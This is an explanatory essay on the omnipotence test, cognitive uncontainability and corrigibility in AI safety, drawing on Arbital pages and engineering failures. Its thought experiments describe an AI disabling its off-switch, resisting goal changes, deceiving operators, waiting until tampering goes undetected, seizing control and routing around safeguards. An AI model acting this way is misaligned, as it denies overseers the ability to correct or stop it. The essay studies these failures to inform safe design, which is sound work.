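# The omnipotence test and cognitive uncontainability in the design of correctable AI

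## What problem were off-switches and low-impact designs meant to solve?

The omnipotence test and cognitive uncontainability are linked ideas in AI safety. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set them out in 2015 and 2016 on Arbital, an online reference site. A design passes the omnipotence test if it would stay harmless, or fail safely, even if the AI suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome. An agent is cognitively uncontainable when an observer cannot hold in mind all the strategies open to it, typically because the agent is smarter than the observer.

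The omnipotence test and cognitive uncontainability both bear on proposals for an AI that would do a job well, halt when its operators told it to, and leave everything outside the job much as it was. Most goals that a designer might write down do not produce such an AI, because of how the agents in these discussions choose what to do.

### Agents that maximise expected utility

An agent here is any system that predicts where its possible actions would lead and chooses among them on that basis. Its goal takes the form of a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a number: the better the outcome by the lights of the goal, the higher the number. Since actions seldom have certain results, the agent multiplies the utility of each outcome by the probability that the action leads to it, and adds up the products:

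EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

EU(a) is the expected utility of action a, P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o given that action, and U(o) is the utility of that outcome. The agent takes the action with the highest expected utility.

Suppose a robot's job is to fetch coffee. Its utility function gives 1 if a cup reaches the desk and 0 if none does, so the expected utility of any plan is the probability that coffee arrives. The café next door has an 80 per cent chance of being open, and one across town has a 95 per cent chance. If the robot can try only one, it crosses town, even if the trip takes three hours, because its utility function does not account for time.

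This is an idealisation, since no real machine can score every action open to it. The arguments below only require a machine that searches many actions and tends to find ones that score well.

### Why a coffee robot would disable its off-switch

Now suppose the robot has an off-switch, and there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody presses it during the errand. If nobody does, the robot has a 95 per cent chance of delivering the coffee. Leaving the switch alone then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 0.95, or 0.855. Disabling it before setting out has an expected utility of 0.95, so the robot disables it.

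Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, used this example in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016) to argue that a machine doesn't need a built-in survival instinct to have a reason to stay switched on. Any purpose gives it that reason, because it cannot achieve the purpose while it is off. The same reasoning could also give it a reason to attack anyone likely to interfere.

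The result would be the same if coffee were replaced with almost any other goal that the agent can serve better by continuing to run. A similar calculation applies to changes in the agent's goal. Arbital's *Corrigibility* gives the example of an agent that collects stamps. If its programmers alter it to prefer bottle caps, the future will contain fewer stamps, so the change is a loss by the agent's current goal. An agent whose programmers are mistaken about its goal also has an incentive to keep them mistaken, since they would otherwise correct it.

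Some people had argued that an AI would have no reason to resist shutdown unless someone explicitly programmed it to preserve itself. *The Off-Switch Game*, a 2017 paper, counters this view with Stephen Omohundro's 2008 argument that self-preservation is likely to be an instrumental goal, meaning one that an agent pursues because it helps achieve another goal. The coffee calculation supports Omohundro's argument, because the robot protects its switch even though its utility function doesn't include survival.

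However, the argument applies only to systems that meet certain conditions, and Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* names two. The system must know that it runs on a computer, that the computer has an off-switch, and that it is less likely to achieve its goal if someone uses the switch. It must also plan backwards from goals to actions across many domains, so that its plan for fetching coffee can include tampering with the switch. A chess program that models only the board meets neither condition. According to Arbital, machine learning was nowhere near meeting these conditions when the page was written.

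Whether the robot tampers with the switch also depends on its skill. Suppose tampering carries a 20 per cent chance that someone notices and stops the robot for good. Tampering is now worth only 0.8 × 0.95, or 0.76, and the robot leaves the switch alone. If practice brings the chance of discovery below 10 per cent, tampering becomes the better plan again, even though the robot's goal has not changed. An observer who watched the robot only before it improved would have seen good behaviour.

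### Why it would ignore the rest of the kitchen

A utility function that values only coffee gives the same score to two plans that are equally likely to deliver it, even if one of them breaks a vase. It scores a plan that wrecks the kitchen and succeeds 95.1 per cent of the time above a tidy plan that succeeds 95 per cent of the time. Russell gives the example of a domestic robot that cooks the family cat for dinner because it does not account for the cat's sentimental value, which exceeds its nutritional value.

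A recurring example on Arbital is the Sorcerer's Apprentice, a fable in which enchanted broomsticks multiply and keep filling a cauldron long after it has overflowed. An expected-utility maximiser could end up doing the same by ordinary calculation. One bucket makes it very probable that the cauldron is full, each further bucket makes it slightly more probable, and the goal doesn't include keeping the floor dry.

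The standard task in this literature is more mundane. Yudkowsky's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (2016) imagines an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can learn and act across many domains as people can. Its users ask it to paint all cars pink. The AGI might paint everything pink to make sure it covers every object that could count as a car. It might choose poisonous paint because that is cheaper, or build tiny self-replicating machines that paint the cars and then keep replicating. The users would reject all of these plans, even though each one satisfies the instruction.

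Forbidding bad effects by name works only if the list is complete. Which features of the world matter, and how much, depends on many human values that nobody has written down in full. The list would also cover only the kinds of damage its writers thought of, and an AI that later gains the ability to affect new things may do damage of other kinds.

### Corrigibility, the shutdown problem and low impact

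An AI is called corrigible if it lets its operators correct, modify and shut it down, and does not try to stop or manipulate them. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), a workshop paper, gave the idea its first formal treatment. Arbital's entry breaks the property into four conditions. A corrigible agent has no preference or incentive to interfere when its operators try to modify, impede or halt it. It does not manipulate or deceive them, above all about features of itself that might lead them to change it. It does not obscure its thought processes. If it modifies itself, builds other agents or hands part of its thinking to outside systems, it keeps the larger system corrigible, or else it has no preference for doing these things.

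The first condition is demanding because it concerns incentives. A designer might leave the coffee robot's goal as it is and subtract points for manipulating people. Arbital objects that the robot would still gain by getting its owner to behave in the same way, so it would have a reason to search for a method that does not technically count as manipulation. Arbital calls this the problem of the nearest unblocked strategy. On this account, a corrigible agent has no incentive to deceive, so an agent that would gain from deceiving but lacks the means is not corrigible.

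The word "corrigibility" has broader and narrower uses. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who also wrote on Arbital, extended it in his post *Corrigibility* to cover systems that help people stay informed, correct mistakes and remain in effective control. *Corrigibility Transformation*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, applies it to goals that allow changes requested through designated channels, which is closer to the original sense.

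The shutdown problem is the part of corrigibility that concerns a single button. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Shutdown problem*, described the aim as an advanced AI that safely suspends itself to disk when someone presses the button, and that neither objects to the button nor tries to stop anyone from pressing it. Yudkowsky split the task in two, and one half is to write a utility function whose best attainable outcome is a quiet suspension. If that function were written carelessly, the agent might build a hidden copy of itself to finish the old job, or seize all the matter it could reach to make absolutely sure that the original stayed off.

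The other half is to join this shutdown goal to the ordinary goal so that the button determines which one the agent pursues, and the agent gains nothing by causing or preventing a press. For example, suppose the coffee robot gets a full point for being off after a press. Coffee is worth at most 0.95 in expectation, so the robot does better by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by frightening its owner. If it gets only half a point, it does better by keeping people away from the button.

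Arbital's *Shutdown problem* also lists harder versions, in which the AI would repair a damaged switch, or would plan its work so that stopping at any moment would be safe. Switching off the computer is not enough if the AI has already released machines that keep working without it.

Arbital's *Low impact* defines a low-impact agent as one intended to avoid disastrous side effects by avoiding large side effects in general, so the designer would not need to say which changes are bad. The agent would look for a way to paint the cars that changed as little else as possible, and it would reject the self-replicating machines because their effects are so large. To build such an agent, a designer needs an impact measure, a number for how much an action changes the world. The agent counts this number as a penalty.

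Low-impact designs are appealing because "big" may be easier to define than "bad," which depends on everything people care about. "Big" might have a compact definition, or at least one that an AI could learn from a manageable amount of training. Arbital rightly presents this as a hope, because a crude measure of impact would also count effects that people want. People who ask for pink cars presumably want to notice that their cars are pink, but such a measure would treat their noticing as a side effect to suppress.

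The idea of an abortable plan combines the two lines of work. Yudkowsky defined it as a plan that the AI can, at any time and fairly quickly, convert into one with low impact. For example, if the operators press the button halfway through the painting, the painting machines should switch off too.

### MIRI and Arbital

MIRI dates its founding to 2000, when Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins set it up as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. They first aimed to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Within a few years Yudkowsky had concluded that aligning such a system with human values would be a separate problem, and the institute turned most of its research to that. It took its present name in 2013 and spent roughly the next five years on foundational mathematical questions. Its work on corrigibility dates from that period. MIRI has since become pessimistic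 about solving the alignment problem in time, and now works mainly on public outreach, calling for a halt to AI development until someone solves it.

Arbital was a separate venture, meant as a successor to Wikipedia. According to *Arbital postmortem*, a January 2018 account by its other co-founder, work on the site began in January 2015 and a private version opened to MIRI at the end of that year. For many months hardly anyone except Yudkowsky used it. The project ended in 2017. Nate Soares, Christiano and others contributed, but Yudkowsky wrote about a quarter of a million words, mostly on AI alignment. That estimate comes from *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, the 2025 announcement that the discussion site LessWrong had taken over the public pages.

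These pages were working notes, and nobody peer-reviewed them. The page on painting cars is labelled "work in progress", and the one on corrigibility still contains a reminder to explain one of its central terms. Many of the pages have comment threads, which contain some of the best objections. For instance, Christiano argued under the car-painting page that most of the listed difficulties should become ordinary learning problems, because people would reject plans with huge side effects and the AI would learn from the rejections. The pages offer definitions, thought experiments and arguments, which a reader can check step by step, but they report almost no experiments.

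### How capable an AI should a designer assume?

Any claim that a safeguard works depends on an assumption about the machine it restrains. The clumsy coffee robot left its switch alone because it would probably have been caught. Similarly, an impact measure that restrains an AI with a simple picture of the world may stop restraining it once that picture becomes more detailed. Arbital warns that an AI could therefore be safe during training but unsafe in later use, and that the change might come only after the AI had become too intelligent to shut down.

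A designer could judge a safeguard against the current system and judge it again whenever the system improves, but would have to notice each improvement in time. Christiano, commenting on Arbital's page about advanced agents, complained that Yudkowsky alternated between assuming an extremely powerful AI and assuming that most of the trouble comes at intermediate levels, where the AI beats people at some tasks and loses at others. Christiano preferred control methods that work across a wide range of abilities. The omnipotence test sets no upper limit on what the AI knows or can do. Whether a designer could safely settle for a lower standard depends partly on how well people can foresee what a more capable system will do.

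## What does the omnipotence test ask of a design, and why?

In *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, a page last updated in April 2016, Yudkowsky proposed the omnipotence test for AI agents that are meant to act in the real world. A design passes if its makers can expect that the AI, if it suddenly became all-knowing and all-powerful, would stay aligned with what they want, or at least avoid catastrophe, or fail safely. If they can predict that the agent might act destructively with unlimited power, Yudkowsky wants them to treat that as a bug.

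The "fail safely" clause makes the test easier to pass than its name suggests. Instead of using unlimited power well, the AI may stop, suspend itself to disk, or ask its users what to do, as long as asking is safe. Yudkowsky accepts that perhaps no AI could be designed to use unlimited power safely, but argues that an AI should still be able to notice that something strange has happened and suspend itself.

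For an agent that does nothing but maximise expected utility, the test has a simple mathematical form. Omniscience turns every probability in the expected-utility formula into 0 or 1, because the agent knows exactly where each action leads. Omnipotence means that every outcome has some action that leads to it. The agent therefore picks the outcome with the highest utility of all:

chosen outcome = the o for which U(o) is greatest

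Whether this agent passes depends entirely on which outcomes its utility function ranks highest. The coffee robot fails because its function gives the highest utility to outcomes with a ruined kitchen as well as to those with a tidy one.

### Advanced-safe and omni-safe designs

The test is the extreme case of a broader requirement. In *Advanced safety*, Yudkowsky and alexei, another of the site's editors, called a proposal advanced-safe if it succeeds, or fails safely, when the AI becomes much smarter than its developers. Their definition lists seven situations that the proposal has to withstand:

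- The agent knows more than people do, or estimates probabilities better.
- It learns facts that people do not know.
- It searches a larger range of strategies than people can consider.
- It meets obstacles on the way to its goal that nobody foresaw in detail.
- It gains power quickly.
- It has more cognitive power than it had when people tested it.
- It uses strategies that would make no sense to people even if someone described them in advance.

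A design is omni-safe if it remains safe even in the limiting case where the agent is certain of every relevant fact and can choose any outcome that anyone could describe.

Yudkowsky and alexei wanted a separate category because some difficulties, such as deception of the programmers, may not appear, or may appear only mildly, until an agent is advanced. If they are right, developers will not learn how to handle these problems from experience with weaker systems. They allowed that a method that is not advanced-safe might be good enough for an agent that runs a known algorithm and does not improve itself, provided that the agent was powerful enough to be useful and its developers could know that it would never become advanced. Even then, the agent might turn out to be unexpectedly strong in one narrow area.

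In the comments under Arbital's *Advanced safety*, a reader asked whether omniscience and omnipotence added anything to the idea of an advanced agent. Checking that a design is advanced-safe requires deciding how much smarter the AI might become and how quickly, and a designer who is attached to the design may choose estimates under which it is safe. One advantage of assuming omniscience and omnipotence is that the designer no longer has to make these estimates.

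### Why a failure in an impossible case might matter

No AI is going to become literally omnipotent, so a designer could fairly ask why it matters what an omnipotent one would do. Yudkowsky answers with an analogy. If NASA's engineers discovered that an alignment of four planets would crash their code and make a rocket's engines explode, they would conclude that the program had a major bug, even if no such alignment was due for a hundred years. Correct code would not blow up the rocket under any alignment, so the failure shows that the code handles some more general case wrongly.

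Arbital's *AI safety mindset* tells the same story about a space probe and all seven other planets, and compares it with practice in computer security. The developers of OpenBSD, an operating system designed to be extremely secure, treat any crash as if it were a security flaw, however exotic its cause. A crash shows that the program can behave in ways its authors did not intend, which an attacker might exploit. Arbital concedes that this practice could be a poor use of resources for a word processor, but recommends it for systems in which failure is catastrophic and engineers cannot wait for things to break before fixing them.

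NASA's record is more mixed than the analogy implies, because NASA knew about an exotic failure in the space shuttle and planned around it. The shuttle's computers could not properly handle a change of year during a flight. Shuttle manager Wayne Hale explained that the programmers of the 1970s had not envisioned flying across the end of the year (Bergin, *NASA solves YERO problem for shuttle*, 2007). Before Discovery's flight of December 2006, the Associated Press reported that NASA had never had a shuttle in space on 31 December or 1 January and had timed this launch to avoid the problem.

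*Year-End Roll-Over (YERO)* (Moses, 2007), a presentation to the board that controlled the shuttle's requirements, reported that at the new year the orbiter's master timing unit went back to day 1 while its main computers counted on to day 366. Ground systems were divided in the same way. This supports Yudkowsky's argument, since a failure on one night of the year came from a general inconsistency in how the shuttle kept time. However, Moses advised against removing the inconsistency, because a complete repair would have altered basic timing services for every flight, at high cost and risk. Moses instead recommended a small software change and a reset procedure, and accepted that there would still be periods when the shuttle could not cross the year's end.

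NASA could work around the bug because it knew when the new year would come and chose its own launch dates. A designer doesn't know when an AI will become more capable, so planning around those gains would be much harder. The shuttle example is therefore a weak reason to tolerate known failures in AI designs. But it shows that removing a general flaw can be riskier than working around it, which the planetary analogy leaves out.

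The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose software errors contributed to patients' deaths, fits the analogy better. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that another model, the Therac-20, contained the same error that was involved in the deaths at Tyler, Texas, but its hardware interlocks (physical safeguards against unsafe operation) limited the consequences. Leveson and Turner also found that fixing each software flaw as it was discovered did not make the Therac-25 safe.

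The argument applies directly to an agent that maximises expected utility. If the agent would do harm when omnipotent, its utility function already ranks some harmful outcome above every acceptable one, and only a lack of options keeps it from pursuing that outcome. Arbital's *Context disaster* gives the example of an AI that scores points for human smiles. At first it can make people smile only by doing its work well. Later it can stretch their faces with robotic fingers, so its behaviour changes although its goal has not. The argument is weaker for a system that does not rank outcomes this way, because its failure at unlimited power may show only that nobody designed it for that situation.

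### Assumptions about what an AI cannot know or do

Suppose the coffee robot's owner says the robot is safe because it will never find out where its off-switch is. This assumption is load-bearing, meaning the whole safety argument fails if it is false. Arbital's *Flag the load-bearing premises* advises people to point out such assumptions so that others can debate them. Under the omnipotence test, designers should go further and not rely on assumptions about what an advanced agent cannot know or do. Yudkowsky's reason is that designers cannot be very confident of any upper limit on the agent's power, or of how much time they would have to react, partly because they cannot list the strategies of something smarter than they are.

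Assumptions of this kind have caused disasters in much simpler systems. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) explains why a European rocket broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its maiden flight. The unit that measured the rocket's orientation and movement tried to convert a number that was too large to fit in 16 bits. Engineers had identified seven variables that could cause such an error but protected only four, reasoning that the other three were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. The software had worked well on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 followed a different path and reached considerably higher horizontal speeds early in its flight. The Board also found that the volume of documentation had obscured the assumption from outside reviewers.

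The engineers left some variables unprotected because they had set a maximum workload of 80 per cent for the unit's computer, and each extra protection would have added to the load. Removing an assumption usually involves a trade-off, and the Board did not tell the engineers to remove them all. *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations*, published by the European Space Agency, tells engineers to identify every implicit assumption about the values that the equipment supplies and to check the range of each variable. It also advises them to confine errors to the task where they occur, wherever that is technically feasible, so that one bad number does not cause everything else to fail.

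Ordinary engineering thus combines checked assumptions with some protection in case they are wrong. Yudkowsky's stricter rule makes most sense where nobody can check the assumptions. Engineers could have worked out how fast Ariane 5 would travel, and a ground test with simulated flight data would have exposed the fault, but no comparable calculation can show what a much smarter agent might discover.

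### Why searching for harm would already be a mistake

An AI that plans searches through its possible actions. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* proposes that an AI should be designed never to come into conflict with its operators, and that designers should therefore never run a search for ways to hurt people. Suppose they keep an AI off the Internet by disconnecting its computer. If the AI would still use the Internet given the chance, it may keep searching for a connection, and the designers are relying on that search to find nothing. Arbital compares such a design, in which one part works against another, to a toaster with a heating element and a tiny refrigerator that cools the bread.

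The main worry is that the search might succeed by a route nobody had imagined. It also wastes computing power, but that would hardly matter if the search were certain to fail. The worry depends on the earlier point that the designers' guesses are unreliable. In a small enough domain they would not have to guess. In noughts and crosses, as Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* points out, one can examine every square and be sure that none of them is a disguised version of a forbidden move, but the real world is too large to check in this way.

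Unlike the warning about guesses, the principle tells designers what to look for. An AI that is searching for a way around its safeguards has a faulty design, and detecting the search can reveal the fault before it does any damage. The principle need not rule out an AI that looks for weak points in its safeguards so that it can report them, since its operators would want that search to succeed.

The principle is hard to follow because useful searches tend to contain harmful ones, as the coffee robot's did. Arbital describes putting the principle into practice as a major open problem.

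### Directing, limiting and opposing

Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* sorts safeguards by how they prevent harm. Directing an AI means giving it the right aims in some domain and enough understanding to act on them well. Limiting it means it does not think or act in domains where its designers have not yet aligned it. Opposing it means assuming it would do wrong if it could, and trying to stop it from succeeding.

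Suppose an AI suddenly gets a connection to the Internet. An AI that its designers have successfully directed will use the connection to do good. A limited AI leaves the connection alone, because its programmers have not approved the Internet as something for it to think about. Designers who rely on opposition try to prevent the connection. They disconnect the computer and put its processors inside a Faraday cage, an enclosure that blocks radio signals, in case the AI finds a way to use its memory chips as a transmitter.

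A design can pass the omnipotence test through direction or limitation, but opposition does not help it pass, because an omnipotent AI could get past any barrier. Arbital also gives a more practical version of the test, in which designers should plan as though the AI will get Internet access "on some random Tuesday". This version is easier to apply because someone might actually connect the AI to the Internet by plugging in the wrong cable.

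Arbital suggests a possible fourth category, stabilising, which covers ordinary software faults such as rounding errors and memory leaks. A sufficiently advanced AI would fix these in itself, but a weaker one might not. Imagining an omnipotent AI is therefore a poor way to find them.

### Pauses, permitted plans and barriers

Yudkowsky would have the AI itself detect any new capability and pause until a programmer had approved its use. The rule would apply even if a sudden gain in capability seemed improbable and the AI had never made one before. A designer might instead ask programmers to monitor the AI and press a pause button if it became unexpectedly powerful, but this assumes that no gain could happen faster than a programmer could react.

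Yudkowsky also recommends listing the plans an AI may use rather than those it may not. Arbital illustrates the trouble with prohibitions through an AI whose goal is human happiness. The AI plans to give people heroin, so the programmers penalise that. It switches to cocaine, and they penalise the other prohibited drugs. It then considers inventing a new drug, paying people to administer heroin, and running advertisements persuading people to take it voluntarily. Each penalty rules out one plan but leaves similar ones available. With a list of permitted plans, a new option stays unavailable until somebody adds it.

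Nobody can list every acceptable plan, so the AI has to generalise from approved examples, and do so narrowly. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* illustrates this with numbers. Suppose 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category, while 4, 14 and 28 do not. "All odd numbers" fits these examples, but it also admits −1 and numbers with hundreds of digits. "All odd numbers between 3 and 19" also fits and admits far fewer numbers. "Only 3, 5, 13 and 19" is narrower still, but an AI that generalised like this could never do anything new.

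The same approach, applied to plans, would lead an AI that has seen five burritos to make a sixth from shop ingredients instead of assembling one with microscopic machines. It might then avoid poisons that nobody had thought to prohibit. It could also ask the user to check any unusual step in its plan. Arbital acknowledges that a powerful search might still find something dangerous inside the boundary, and that user checks have their own problems. If safety depends on the boundary, the boundary has to be advanced-safe.

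Barriers such as Faraday cages remain useful as a second line of defence. Yudkowsky, in *Niceness is the first line of defense*, asks designers to begin as if no barriers existed, so that they concentrate on building an AI that does not want to hurt people however much power it has. He then asks them to assume they have failed and add whatever barriers are realistic. At this stage it is reasonable to estimate what the AI can actually do. Arbital compares these barriers to the concrete containment shell of a nuclear power station, which is built even though nobody intends the core to melt.

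The Therac-20's interlocks show how useful a second line of defense can be, but its usefulness depends on how independent it is of the first. Ariane 5's backup measuring unit ran the same software as the main one and had failed for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier.

### An agent with four possible outcomes

A made-up example shows both what the test catches and what it misses. Suppose an agent's task is to paint a car pink, and that it gives scores to four outcomes:

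| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| Seize control of the world | 100 |
| Paint the car cleanly | 10 |
| Paint the car with poisonous paint | 8 |
| Do nothing | 0 |

The agent always takes the highest-scoring outcome within its reach. At first it cannot seize control, so it paints cleanly. It might do this for years, and anyone who judged it by its record would call it safe. It still fails the omnipotence test, because with unlimited power it would seize control. Relying on its good record means assuming that it will never be able to.

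Suppose the designers remove "seize control" from the list, so that the agent never considers it, however powerful it becomes. Clean painting now has the highest score, and the agent passes. Then the workshop runs out of safe paint. The agent can only use poisonous paint, which scores 8, or do nothing, which scores 0, so it uses the poisonous paint.

| Outcomes within reach | Choice of the original agent | Choice after the removal |
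|---|---|---|
| Everything on the agent's list | Seize control | Paint cleanly |
| Clean painting, poisonous painting, nothing | Paint cleanly | Paint cleanly |
| Poisonous painting, nothing | Use poisonous paint | Use poisonous paint |

Passing the omnipotence test does not prove that an agent is safe at limited power. An omnipotent agent can always get the outcome it most prefers, so the test examines only that outcome. A weaker agent may have to settle for an outcome it ranks lower, so its safety also depends on how it ranks the rest.

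Limited power also gives an agent reasons to interfere with people that an omnipotent agent would not have. Suppose the coffee robot's designer adds a bonus of 0.01 for leaving the off-switch intact. With unlimited power, the robot's best outcome is coffee on the desk at once and an intact switch, worth 1.01, so it leaves the switch alone. With ordinary power, leaving the switch alone is worth 0.855 + 0.01 = 0.865, while disabling it is still worth 0.95, so the robot disables it.

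Yudkowsky's text guards against part of this problem by asking for an agent that stays harmless or fails safely whatever new capability or knowledge it gains. This covers the stages on the way to unlimited power as well as the end point. But it does not cover losses, and the painting agent did harm after losing an option. Designers would still have to examine how an agent behaves when it is short of time, information or materials such as paint.

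### What a pause rule has to detect

Suppose the operators approved the original painting agent when it could reach only the last three outcomes, and required it to pause and ask before doing anything else if it became able to reach any other outcome. When it becomes able to seize control, it pauses. It now passes the test, even though seizing control still has the highest score.

This works only if the rule takes effect before the agent chooses. If pausing were another outcome with a score of 0, the agent would compare it with 100 and seize control. Even if the rule were separate from the scoring, an agent that could foresee the pause would have a reason to disable the rule beforehand, much as the coffee robot has a reason to disable its switch. The agent must therefore have no incentive to interfere with the rule, which is also the central requirement for a shutdown button.

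The same rule would do nothing when the safe paint ran out, because the agent would have gained no new option. To prevent that harm, the agent must also pause whenever its best available plan is not on a permitted list. If the list contains only clean painting and doing nothing, the agent will stop and ask for more paint. This works only if the operators approved each outcome individually and the agent can tell safe paint from poisonous paint. If the operators had approved "painting the car" in general after watching it go well, the list would already allow poisonous paint.

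It is also unclear what should count as a new capability. An agent that learns gains small abilities all the time. If it paused for each one, it would get little done, and Arbital recognises the danger of making an AI "safe but useless". But if it ignored small gains, they could add up to a large one. Some gains also come from outside the agent, for example when someone connects its computer to a network. The detector would therefore have to track what the agent could achieve in its surroundings, and keep working as the agent became smarter.

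A pause rule thus replaces an assumption about the agent's capability with an assumption about the detector. This is probably an improvement, because designers build the detector and can test it with staged capability gains, but they don't control what the agent will discover. The design's safety still depends on the new assumption being true.

Pausing must also be harmless. When Ariane 5's measuring unit detected its error, it shut down, as its specification required. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board concluded that this shutdown "finally proved fatal", because the rocket could not fly without the unit. The board recommended that sensors should never stop sending their best available data. The shuttle's year-end reset would take guidance functions out of service for less than two minutes, but Moses ruled it out during launch, rendezvous and landing. An agent painting a car can stop at almost any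 time, but one landing an aircraft would need to hand over the controls first.

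## Why can't a smarter agent's strategies be listed in advance?

Yudkowsky argues for the omnipotence test partly because designers cannot list the strategies of an agent smarter than they are. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives this condition its name.

Whether an agent is uncontainable depends on who is watching and what the agent is doing. A novice facing a strong chess program can list its legal moves (there are 20 at the start of the game) but will miss most of the plans behind them. A grandmaster will think of more of those plans, and a stronger program may think of nearly all of them. In noughts and crosses, the nine squares can be filled in at most 362,880 orders, and a few simple rules are enough for perfect play. A novice can soon learn those rules, and the best machine can then do no better than draw.

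A machine that plays noughts and crosses is also a physical object, so its options are not limited to the nine squares on the board. In an example from Arbital, such a machine uses its transistors as a radio, gets onto the Internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent. Anyone who argues that an agent is containable because its domain is simple must also show that it cannot act outside that domain.

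An agent can be uncontainable without being smarter than people. Even an agent that is worse than people overall may surprise them by searching a part of the option set that they find hard to search. Arbital suggests that most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things fit this description.

### The Deep Blue argument

The classic explanation for uncontainability is Vinge's principle, named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes Vinge on his attempt to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it, saying that no one, including Vinge, could write such a story. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* applies the idea to agents in general, stating that a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one when perfect play is out of reach.

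The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The argument has four steps:

1. Suppose a person can predict exactly which move Deep Blue would make in any position.
2. That person can sit down at a board and make the predicted move on every turn.
3. Anyone who does this plays at least as well as Deep Blue.
4. Deep Blue plays better than the person, so the supposition is false.

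The fourth step fails in noughts and crosses because a practised person plays as well as any machine, so the principle applies only where perfect play is impossible in practice.

The argument rules out flawless prediction, but not good guesses. If Deep Blue has only one way to save its queen, a weak player can probably see it. But if a player has a 90 per cent chance of guessing each move correctly, and the guesses are independent, the chance of getting 40 in a row is 0.9^40, or about 1.5 per cent. The moves the player misses may also be the ones that decide the game.

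The argument also leaves open why a prediction fails. The person may never have thought of the winning move, or may have thought of it and wrongly dismissed it. Only the first is a failure to list the options. In rock, paper, scissors, a player can list all three options and still not know which one the opponent will play. The difference matters for safety because designers who could list everything an AI might do, and judge each item correctly, could forbid the harmful ones without knowing which the AI would choose. Vinge's principle alone does not rule this out.

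A commenter on Arbital's page about the principle raised a different objection, that a person could predict Deep Blue's every move by working through its calculations on paper. The commenter suspected that Deep Blue was merely faster than people, and thought the principle applied to it only under time limits. Arbital's wording already partly addresses this, because it describes programmers as unable to predict the moves "without machine aid".

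Such a calculation is logically possible. But if a program examined 100 million positions in a second, a person examining one per second without a break would need more than three years to do the same work. The person would also be running the program rather than predicting it. Designers could do much the same with an AI by running it on an isolated computer and reading its plan before anyone carried it out, but they might still not know what effects the plan would have.

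### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

A player who cannot predict Deep Blue's moves can still predict that it will win. Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue.

Before each of Deep Blue's turns, the player writes down a probability for every legal move. A player with no idea what is coming could give each of 20 moves a probability of 5 per cent. RandomBlue chooses its move at random, using those probabilities. The player therefore has the same expectations about Deep Blue's next move as about RandomBlue's, yet expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue.

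A surprising move also has opposite implications depending on which of the two opponents plays it. Suppose the player gave a rook sacrifice a 1 per cent chance, and the opponent plays it. If the opponent is RandomBlue, the sacrifice is probably a blunder, and the player can expect to win sooner. Deep Blue plays only the move it scores highest, so its sacrifice is probably better than the player realised.

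The probabilities for individual moves leave out the fact that Deep Blue chooses moves because they lead towards a win. According to Arbital, this gap exists only because the player cannot calculate where every sequence of moves leads. On its account, people can still know some things about agents smarter than themselves, and may even recognise good design without knowing its purpose. For example, someone who found superconducting cables in an alien machine could guess that they carried electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity was for.

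This prediction covers only what the agent is trying to achieve, so it gives a designer limited reassurance. Someone can be confident that Deep Blue will win without knowing which pieces will be left on the board. Similarly, the owner of a very capable coffee robot can expect coffee but can't predict how the robot will get it, and so can't predict what state the kitchen will be left in.

The prediction also requires knowing the agent's goal. Deep Blue's programmers wrote its criterion for choosing moves, but Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay on predicting AI systems, argue that developers who train a system don't have this advantage. They imagine a robot that has learned to find a red square in a labyrinth. It may have learned to prefer red floors instead, and if so, it might start painting the ground once it got some red paint. They grant that engineering a known goal directly into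 the system would solve the problem, but they see no reason to expect such systems soon. Developers can still gather evidence about what a system has learned, but their predictions will be only as good as that evidence.

### Strategies that people would not recognise

Strong cognitive uncontainability adds the condition that the observer would not recognise that a winning strategy works even if shown it beforehand. Arbital's example is a person in the 11th century who wants to cool a house. This person might think of running river water over nearby surfaces, and would understand the idea if someone else suggested it. But if shown a drawing of an air conditioner without an explanation, they would not see that it could cool the house.

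An air conditioner compresses a refrigerant gas, which heats it, and releases that heat outdoors. The refrigerant then expands, cools, and absorbs heat from the house. Even a clever person who didn't know how pressure affects temperature, or that electricity could drive a compressor, would have no reason to expect cold air from a drawing of the machine, because cleverness alone doesn't reveal such facts about the world.

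Chess is different because both sides know all the rules. A player who is shown a winning combination, along with the replies to each defence, can usually confirm that it works. Human review could therefore be a useful safeguard against an agent that is uncontainable only in the ordinary sense, since people can check plans they would not have thought of. If the agent is strongly uncontainable, reviewers might read every line of a plan and still miss its main effect.

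Reviewers could ask for an explanation, and an 11th-century listener could presumably learn some physics, but the explanation would come from the agent under review. Reviewers could also reject every plan they did not fully understand, but they would then lose useful ones, such as the plan for an air conditioner.

### Unknown domains and known physics

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, collects arguments for and against strong uncontainability. One argument in favour is that some domains are complicated and only partly understood. For example, people have often been surprised by newly discovered ways to exploit human psychology, so there are probably others that nobody has found.

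People in the 10th century could not have anticipated 20th-century technology, even though the people who developed it were of the same species. It would be odd if the present generation were the first to have found all the relevant laws of nature.

This comparison shows that a gap in knowledge can produce strong uncontainability, but it is weaker evidence that a gap in intelligence can. People in the 20th century had the results of many generations of experiments, but they did not have noticeably better brains. A very intelligent AI would gain a similar advantage only if it could make discoveries from existing data or run its own experiments, and how quickly it could do so is a separate question.

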